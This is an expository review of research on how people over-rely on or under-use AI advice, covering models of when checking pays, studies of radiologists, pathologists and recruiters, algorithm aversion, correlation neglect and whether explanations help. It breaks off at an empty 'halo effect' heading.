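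Study 5 measured how much people would pay to save effort. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the suggested exit, for 100 credits, and solving it with the path as well, for fewer credits. The lower offer changed after each choice until it settled near the point where participants valued the two options equally. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for a drawn path than for a written one.

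The path results don't clearly show that people choose how much to check. A drawn path makes checking easier, but it also makes a check more likely to catch a mistake, because a line through a wall is hard to miss. Participants may have checked no more often than before and still caught more mistakes. The bonus study is the best evidence that people do choose, because the money didn't change what was on the screen. A fiftyfold increase in pay had a clear but modest effect, reducing over-reliance less than drawing the path did.

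### When a check pays

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how these influences combine. A check pays when

q × d × L > c

where

- q is the chance that the advice is wrong,
- d is the chance that a check finds the error,
- L is the loss from an error that gets through, and
- c is the cost of the check.

Suppose diagnostic software is wrong in 5% of cases and a radiologist's check finds 80% of its errors. On average, she catches four errors in 100 checks, or one in 25, so checking is worthwhile only if the harm from an error outweighs the effort of 25 checks. If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, the harm must outweigh the effort of 125 checks, because she catches only one error in that many.

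This is why people check an AI less when it is more accurate. Suppose a check takes the radiologist one minute, an error leads to 30 minutes of amended reports and awkward phone calls, and checking never leads her to reject correct advice.

| Software's error rate | Loss needed for a check to pay | Does she check? | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 minutes | yes | 2.0% |
| 5% | 25 minutes | yes | 1.0% |
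| 2% | 62.5 minutes | no | 2.0% |
| 1% | 125 minutes | no | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,250 minutes | no | 0.1% |

If a radiologist catches 80% of the errors made by software that errs in 5% of cases, 1% of cases go wrong. If the hospital switches to software that errs in 2% of cases and she stops checking, twice as many errors get through. If the new software errs in 1% of cases, the final error rate is the same as before. The radiologist saves a minute per X-ray, which may be worthwhile, but a manager who expected errors to fall fivefold would see no fall. If the radiologist had kept checking the 1% software, only 0.2% of cases would have gone wrong.

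Friction changes this calculation by making acceptance take time too. Suppose the screen holds back the "accept" button for 40 seconds, and she can use that time to study the image. A one-minute check now takes only 20 seconds longer than accepting, so the loss needed to justify a check falls to a third of its former level. She would start checking the 2% software (about 21 minutes) but still not the 1% software (about 42 minutes). However, she could also spend the delay looking at her phone instead of the image.

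### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Dell'Acqua derives a similar result and tests it on professionals. In his model, a person who makes the effort always reaches the right answer. Decisions are therefore perfect when the machine is useless, because the person does all the work, and also when it is flawless. Errors occur in between, where the machine still makes mistakes but is good enough that people stop making the effort.

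Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results come from the other 32, which had no feedback. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

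| Group | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| AI always right | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

(The figures for the AI groups are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.)

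As the account predicts, recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. But they took about as long as recruiters with no AI, and the small difference could be due to chance, so the 85% AI did not clearly reduce recruiters' effort. The 75% AI made recruiters take longer, perhaps because they had to work out when to believe it, but they opened barely any more sections of each application.

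The evidence for Dell'Acqua's best-known claim, that the weaker AI led to better decisions, is thin. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.5). A second score, which gave recruiters more credit for being confident when right, favoured the weaker AI more strongly, but with borderline significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

Extra care did not always lead recruiters to reject the right recommendations either. Recruiters with the 75% AI rejected about 47 of every 100 recommendations, although only about 25 were wrong, so at least 22 of those rejections were mistakes. Collins (2024), in the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done about 11 points better without its recruiters. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

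### What the account does not explain

The recruiters with the flawless AI are hard to explain with the cost-benefit account. Dell'Acqua told them that its recommendations had been correct in more than 99% of cases, and eight practice rounds with feedback gave them no reason to doubt it. Copying every answer would have earned them the accuracy bonus and let them finish early, but they rejected about 15% of the recommendations and spent nearly as long on each application as recruiters working alone. This AI also raised accuracy by only 11 points among recruiters who reported considerable experience in the field, compared with 17 among the rest. Professional pride or algorithm aversion seems a more likely explanation than a calculation about effort.

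The account also doesn't explain why people look at the evidence and defer anyway. The radiologists who read mammograms less accurately after wrong recommendations had to read the images as part of their job, so looking took no extra effort. But the advice affected what they saw or how they judged it, which in the model means a lower d. If seeing the software's verdict first halves a radiologist's chance of catching an error, from 80% to 40%, then at an error rate of 5% the loss from an error must exceed 50 times the effort of a check, instead of 25, for the check to be worthwhile. Bias and the choice to skip checking can therefore reinforce each other, since a check that mostly confirms the software's verdict is hardly worth making.

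The account is also rather easy to defend against unfavorable results. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early when no large effect appeared, and later suggested that the five-paragraph "hard" passages had been too easy. They may well be right, since at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed or searched the text. But when their prediction about medium mazes failed, they also said that those mazes may not have been hard enough. If researchers decide how hard a task was only after seeing the results, no result can count against the account. Measuring beforehand how burdensome people find the effort, as Study 5 could have allowed, would make the test fairer.

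### Misjudging the odds

To decide sensibly whether to check, people also need a fair idea of how often the advice is wrong, and those who rarely check have little chance to get one. If the radiologist checks one case in ten and the software errs in 1% of cases, she will find an error about once in 1,250 cases. Until then, the software will appear to her to be always right. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback during the main part of their experiments, and many workplaces give little.

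The error rate alone does not determine how much people check. The students in the 1999 flight simulation underestimated their aid's accuracy, which should have made them check more, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. Wording can also affect people's estimates. Collins notes that Dell'Acqua's descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as percentages. The better AI had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", and the company was "very pleased" with the first and "pleased" with the second. The recruiters may have reacted to these words. In pilot studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that details such as a progress bar or a name for the AI changed their results, although a name does not affect whether an answer is right.

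The loss from an error is even harder to judge. A patient with a missed fracture may go to another hospital, and the radiologist who missed it may never find out. The loss then seems close to zero to her, so under the model she would rarely check, however often the software failed.

### Who bears the loss

Even a radiologist who estimates everything correctly may check too little, because the patient bears most of the harm from a missed break, which can go untreated for weeks. If that harm is equivalent to losing 10,000 minutes, a one-minute check is worth making even when the software errs in only 0.1% of cases. If she considers only the 30 minutes of trouble that a missed break causes her, the check isn't worth making even when the software errs in 2% of cases. The hospital hired her to look after the patient's interest, but if it rewards her for the number of X-rays she reads, every check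 reduces her reward.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, treat this as a fault in how organisations pay people. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

where the reward is for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time alone, earns 6p per right answer with no penalty, and values the effort of working it out at 1p. She will accept any advice with at least a 63% chance of being right, although she would do better by thinking for herself. An extra payment for right answers that she reaches alone would correct this, and it has to equal the effort divided by her chance of success, here 1.25p.

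In one experiment, 180 people identified objects in 30 distorted images with an AI's help, and some could earn a bonus for working independently. The AI was stronger on ten of the images, people were stronger on ten, and the two were about equal on the rest. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p whenever they solved the image independently. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for independent work only where the AI had low confidence. Maximum earnings were £1.80 in every group. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results. The bonus for every image led people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of accuracy, for instance by working alone where the AI was better.

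Financial incentives do not improve every part of the decision. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that payments and penalties made people ask for AI advice less and answer more accurately, but people with access to the advice still rarely admitted that they did not know. A hospital would also struggle to copy the targeted bonus, because it would have to know which readings were correct and which ones the radiologist had worked out for herself.

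## Conditions that raise or lower reliance

Even a hospital that cannot pay radiologists for independent readings decides how many X-rays they must read in an hour, who reads them, and whether the software shows its result automatically. Each of these conditions can change how much people rely on advice. Reliance can also change when the software has just made an obvious mistake or agrees with the person using it, which the hospital controls less.

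### Time pressure and anchoring

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Two weeks later, participants judged the same images with a working AI system, which was accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

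The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong without the AI switched to the right side, again matching the AI. Experts who switched sides to match the AI were therefore wrong more often than right, even though its advice brought estimates closer to the truth overall.

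The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. But some of the 38 cases may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert whose first estimate was 24% might have said 27% on a second look anyway. No group judged the images twice without the AI, so this can't be ruled out.

Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each. But in those cases the final estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak because they did not test the difference statistically, and with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

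There is better evidence that hurried experts give advice more weight. The study used a variant of the weight of advice:

- Reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − advice| + |final estimate − first estimate|)

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The reliance score always falls between 0 and 1, but it ignores the direction in which experts change their estimates. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then says 10% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. If haste makes estimates more erratic, it could therefore raise the score without making anyone rely more on the AI. However, a separate regression that accounts for direction also suggests that reliance was higher with the countdown. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on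 the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret these weights as a moderate anchoring effect, but a weight near one half can be reasonable. If two people are equally good at a task and judge independently, the average of their estimates will usually be better than either one. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less than when it was good, and this is a better sign of anchoring.

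Some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less. The type of pressure may matter. A pathologist with a backlog can hurry through easy slides and spend longer on a hard one, which a 10-second countdown doesn't allow.

### Professional experience

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image appeared beside a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

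All the radiologists did well when the suggested grade was right, with about 80% correct among the least experienced and 82% among the most experienced. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 45% among the most experienced. The 45% is imprecise because only a handful of participants were in the most experienced group. The suggestion appeared together with the image, so the study can't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made unaided.

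The pathology study found a similar pattern. It divided participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, or 0.18 from the lowest to the highest, on a scale where the average was about 0.5. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the estimate is not a reliable guide to beginners. This result shows how much the experts relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it in the right cases.

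Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, but their confidence could have been either a cause or a result of following the advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes earlier findings that people tend to rely on an AI more when they consider it accurate and know little about the subject themselves. When they feel sure of their own skill, they may ignore even a demonstrably reliable system. Confidence therefore helps people reject bad advice only if they tend to be confident when they are right.

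### Seeing the system make a mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five studies, participants chose whether a statistical model or a human, often themselves, would forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students had done on their course. More accurate forecasts earned them more money. Participants who had first seen the model make practice forecasts, and learned how far off each one was, chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

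Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated a quantity, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then received a number as advice. Those told that the advice came from an algorithm gave it more weight than those told that the same advice came from people. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 for algorithmic advice in that research, which is well above the usual 0.3 for advice in general.

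The two findings are compatible, because the experiments differed in three ways:

- **What people had seen.** Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to use the model before they had seen its errors.
- **What they compared it with.** Logg compared an algorithm with other people's judgment, whereas Dietvorst's participants often had to choose between a model and themselves. In one of Logg's own experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.
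- **How they could respond.** Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the advice. Dietvorst's had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

Together, these results suggest that people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm but lose faith in it too quickly once it fails. Some loss of faith is reasonable. Suppose a radiologist has seen her software read 19 of 20 difficult X-rays correctly before it gets the next one wrong. Its record falls from 95% to about 90%. If she reads 80% of such X-rays correctly on her own and cannot tell which of the software's readings are wrong, she should still follow it. Going back to her own judgment because of that one mistake would be algorithm aversion.

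The independence that helped experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions can also make experts reject good ones. Logg and her colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

People may also underuse good advice without having seen the adviser make a mistake. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milan-Bicocca, describes research in which people fell furthest short of the best possible use of advice when the adviser was very good, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. People seemed to accept that the adviser usually knew more, but too often decided that the current case was an exception.

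### When an answer is already there

Marcoccia and colleagues studied how the availability of an AI's answer affects whether people guess or admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the fifth.

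In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know": without AI | "I don't know": with AI | Right answers: without AI | Right answers: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | no | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b (310 people) | no | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
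| 2 (812 people) | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unpaid participants with the AI almost never said "I don't know", and they gave about a third as many right answers as those without it (9.2% against 27.5%). Their number of right answers would not have fallen if they had used the AI only where they had no idea, so many must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. In Experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants were also much more confident with the AI, averaging 75.9 out of 100 against 29.6 without it.

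Payment reduced requests for advice only slightly, from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9 in Experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Experiment 3. It increased "I don't know" answers by only a few points in the AI groups, and had no clear effect on them in Experiment 2. The effect of payment on these answers was similarly small with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken it.

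The participants' losses show how small the correction was. In the paid part of Experiment 4, participants could avoid losing any money by declining every question. People with the AI were right on 14% of questions and declined 7%, so they were wrong on about 79%. They lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without the AI.

The participants' behavior is less clearly irrational. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and they had some reason to expect a right answer if chatbots had usually answered their factual questions correctly in the past.

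The choice of questions also prevents the experiments from showing how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. The three newer models the researchers checked (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With one of those models, participants might have given more right answers than people working alone, and fewer "I don't know" answers would then have been an improvement. Nobody has tested whether they become just as rare when the advice is usually right. The study also used a single kind of trivial question and small payments, and it had not been peer reviewed when co-author Valerio Capraro discussed it with IBM Think.

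Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a "System 3", artificial thinking outside the brain, to the two systems of intuition and deliberation. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right, so their results cover both its correct and incorrect answers. According to a summary by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

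Both studies found that a wrong answer from an AI can raise confidence while lowering accuracy, and that payment does not fully prevent this. However, they measure different things, as Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right but not whether people would rather have given no answer. The term "surrender" also implies that people thought little, which accuracy and confidence alone cannot establish.

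### When the AI agrees

Agreement between a person and an AI is reassuring only to the extent that they used different evidence. Suppose a faint line on an X-ray makes a radiologist 80% sure of a fracture, and the software also puts the probability at 80%. If fractures and intact bones were equally likely beforehand and the software used completely different evidence, she should now be 94% sure, because odds of 4 to 1 combine with odds of 4 to 1 to make 16 to 1. If the software responded only to the same faint line, she should remain 80% sure. Treating shared evidence as if it were independent is called correlation neglect.

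Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this mistake leads to wrong decisions. In their model, the person and the AI each have some evidence for one of two answers. The person adds the two together, giving each a weight, and picks the answer that the total favours. If h is the person's capability, a is the AI's, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, the best weights are:

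- Weight on own evidence = (h − aλ) ÷ (h − aλ²)
- Weight on the AI's evidence = h(1 − λ) ÷ (h − aλ²)

Someone who neglects the overlap but trusts the AI fully gives both a weight of 1, whatever the value of λ. If the person and the AI are equally capable, the best weights are both 1 ÷ (1 + λ), so using 1 makes the total larger but doesn't change which answer it favours. With half the evidence shared, the radiologist in the example should be 86% sure of a fracture. If she neglects the overlap, she will be 94% sure, but she will report a fracture either way.

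Correlation neglect makes decisions worse when a weak AI repeats much of what the person already knows, because she gives its advice more weight than the small amount of new information justifies. If she trusts the AI fully, this happens when λ, the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, is above one half and the AI's capability is below (2λ − 1) times her own. If 90% of the AI's evidence is shared, the advice makes her decisions worse when the AI's capability is below 80% of hers. A slightly better AI can do more harm than a very weak one, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

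However, the harm is small. The model's formulas imply that someone who is right 76% of the time alone, and shares 90% of the AI's evidence, would fall to about 75% at worst. Even with complete overlap, people who trust the AI fully would do at most about 1.5 percentage points worse than they would alone. People who trust the AI too much could lose more accuracy.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to numerical estimates and separates two effects of overlap. The AI adds less new information, and the person counts the shared information twice. A hospital could therefore gain more from software that detects what its radiologists tend to miss than from equally accurate software that detects what they already see.

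In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right. The data in Kong and colleagues' paper point to a different problem. They come from an existing experiment in which online workers answered exam questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 cases analysed, accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with the AI. The overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the level at which the paper's model predicts harm. The data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how aware of it they were.

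Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers underused the AI, giving its information about 29% of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, the workers scored 85%, while the AI alone scored 88%. They adopted its answer in about 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that weighed their confidence against the AI's accuracy would have adopted it in 92% and scored 88%. With Llama, the same rule made results 1.4 points worse, perhaps because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad answers, which the rule could not.

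The 29% probably overstates the workers' distrust. The researchers measured the AI's reliability on each question by running the model up to 50 times, but each worker saw only one response. A worker could not know that the AI answered one question correctly every time and another only half the time. Workers may have given the AI's answers too little weight partly because they lacked this information.

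### When the AI disagrees

People can reject advice and still be affected by it. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School tested this with 440 people in a study that Salvador (2026) describes in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below the participant's prediction.

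Participants were less confident after seeing the conflicting estimate, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it. The usual measures of reliance would show no influence on these people because their answers did not change. The loss of confidence could still matter at work, for example if a radiologist keeps her correct reading but is no longer sure of it and orders an unnecessary scan.

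Every group in the study received advice, so some of the fall may come simply from asking people to reconsider. The advice was also scripted and concerned a stranger's generosity, a subject people may doubt an AI knows anything about.

These results seem to conflict with the film experiments, in which access to AI advice made people far more confident. The results probably differ because Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to an answer, which the AI then contradicted. Most people in the film experiments had little idea of the answer before the AI gave them one.

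Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. Where it did, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference where it did not match accuracy. People who know when they are likely to be wrong can therefore be more selective about advice, although the advice in this study contained no real information.

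### The conditions compared

| Condition | Effect on reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Raises the weight on advice; no increase in how often wrong advice overturns right judgments | Limited: Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 experts, and earlier studies disagree |
| Seeing the AI's estimate (anchoring) | Pulls estimates about halfway towards it, and less far when it is poor | Moderate for the pull; weak for calling all of it a bias |
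| More professional experience | Lowers reliance on both good and bad advice | Moderate: studies of radiologists and pathologists agree, but both are small |
| Seeing the system make a mistake | Lowers reliance, often too far | Good for forecasting tasks: Dietvorst and colleagues found it in several studies |
| Believing that advice comes from an algorithm and not from people | Raises reliance among lay people who have not seen it fail | Good for lay people, but Logg and colleagues found that experts discounted it |
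| An AI answer to a question the person finds hard | Raises reliance and nearly eliminates "I don't know" | Strong for wrong answers about films, from Marcoccia and colleagues; untested for AI that is usually right |
| Small payments and penalties | Lower reliance on wrong advice slightly | Moderate: three large experiments, all with the same six questions |
| AI that repeats what the person already knows | Can make agreement too reassuring | Mostly theoretical: the data of Kong and colleagues show under-reliance instead |
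| AI that contradicts the person's answer | Lowers confidence, even among people who reject the advice | Weak: one study, with scripted advice and no group without it |

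## When explanations fail to stop people accepting wrong advice

Most of these conditions would do less harm if people could tell which advice was wrong. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), who build systems that show reasons for their output, hoped to make that possible. If software reports a broken wrist and highlights a speck of dust on the X-ray as its reason, the radiologist should see that the reason is bad and reject the advice. To do so, she has to

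1. read the explanation,
2. understand it,
3. compare it with the X-ray, and
4. act on any mismatch.

The hope also depends on the software, because she can only catch wrong advice this way if it comes with visibly bad reasons.

In early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. People could therefore have improved their accuracy simply by agreeing with the AI more often. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

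### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and after screening had about 100 in each group. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions like those in law-school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions.

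Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and sometimes also words that supported the opposite answer. For law-school questions, the researchers wrote short arguments because no automatic method gave reasonable ones. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and could earn a bonus that they would have missed by copying the AI.

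On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate, while those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, which was better than the AI alone. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88% accuracy, which was not significantly different from the 89% without them. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages didn't show. On book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people with only the confidence score. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing them.

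Better explanations did not make participants' decisions more accurate. For some participants, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own.

The participants were online workers using a language model from before the chatbot era. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer without a confidence score, so it can't show whether explanations help people who don't see one. Later results are mixed. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

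### Where the steps break

Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI and analysed a sample of the answers. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% said they had used them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, though others may have done so without mentioning it. More people (9%) mentioned using the explanations' highlights to skim the review instead of reading it in full.

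People may accept an explanation that contains nothing to understand. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Eiband and colleagues with "placebic" explanations, which were worded like reasons but gave no relevant information. Participants trusted the system about as much with these as with real explanations.

One book review in Bansal and colleagues' study began with praise but ended negatively. The AI called it positive and highlighted a sentence of praise. A participant who compared the highlight with the review would find no mismatch, because the sentence was positive, and might never reach the ending. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this kind of failure "plausible but wrong".

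Advice can be "right for the wrong reason", as Fok and Weld put it, so rejecting it because of a bad explanation may be a mistake. Someone who suspects that the advice is wrong still has to find the right answer herself. Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

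### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' study, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. The path drawn in the maze experiments did this well. Mazes, like many problems in computer science, are slow to solve but quick to check.

The same type of explanation can pass this test in one task and fail it in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm is enough to answer the question, but a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to show whether a whole review is positive.

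A small change to the question can also make an explanation useless. Suppose the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help people outperform the AI, but drawing only one path would not.

If answers are easy to check, even a poor adviser can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time alone and gets advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when it is right, she accepts those answers and solves the other cases herself:

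0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

She scores 82%, two points more than she would alone.

Fok and Weld tested the argument against past research. They sorted 29 results by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's advice and whether the person and AI together did better than either did alone.

| Explanation allowed verification? | Pair beat both person and AI? | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
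| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Two of the three results in the middle row come from Bansal and colleagues. The five in the last row include those from the mazes, the trivia questions and the questions answered from Wikipedia.

The argument fits every result, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. For example, they counted written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for law-school questions. This is plausible because a fact is easier to look up than an argument is to assess, but someone else might have classified them differently. Their prediction about the three exits would be a fairer test because they made it in advance.

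The argument is discouraging for many of the decisions in which people most want explanations. When software predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer at the time, and the outcome depends partly on chance. A radiologist can partly check what software finds on an X-ray. A highlighted area shows her where to look, but she still has to judge whether a faint line is a fracture. If the software highlights nothing, she has to search the whole image to be sure it missed nothing.

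### The white-box paradox

Engineers call a system whose workings are visible a white box. Cabitza and his colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases in which a persuasive explanation leads people to accept wrong advice. They looked for it in two medical studies, reported in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023).

In one study, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans, they also saw a map of the regions that had most influenced the AI. In the other, 44 cardiology doctors read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote its explanations and deliberately made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant. The table shows accuracy when the doctors gave their own diagnosis before seeing the advice.

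| Readers | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, less experienced | 77% | 84% | 73% |
| MRI, more experienced | 81% | 85% | 80% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% |

Doctors were less accurate with explanations on MRI scans and slightly more accurate with them on ECGs. When they saw the advice from the start, explanations changed accuracy by no more than two points. Across both workflows, the effect of explanations on accuracy was not statistically significant in either study (p = 0.095 for MRI and 0.081 for ECG). The less experienced MRI group had only four radiologists, so its 11-point drop may not be typical.

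The evidence about reliance is stronger. When doctors diagnosed first, explanations significantly increased automation bias in both studies. In the ECG study, doctors also accepted more valid corrections, which helps explain why their accuracy didn't fall.

These results show that explanations can make doctors more compliant, but not that persuasiveness was the cause, because neither study compared persuasive explanations of wrong advice with unpersuasive ones. *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a questionnaire study of 44 cardiology doctors reading ECGs, found that trust, the perceived quality of explanations and a tendency to defer to the machine were correlated, which indirectly supports the idea that persuasiveness was the cause. But doctors who already tend to defer may rate explanations more generously.

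### The halo effect

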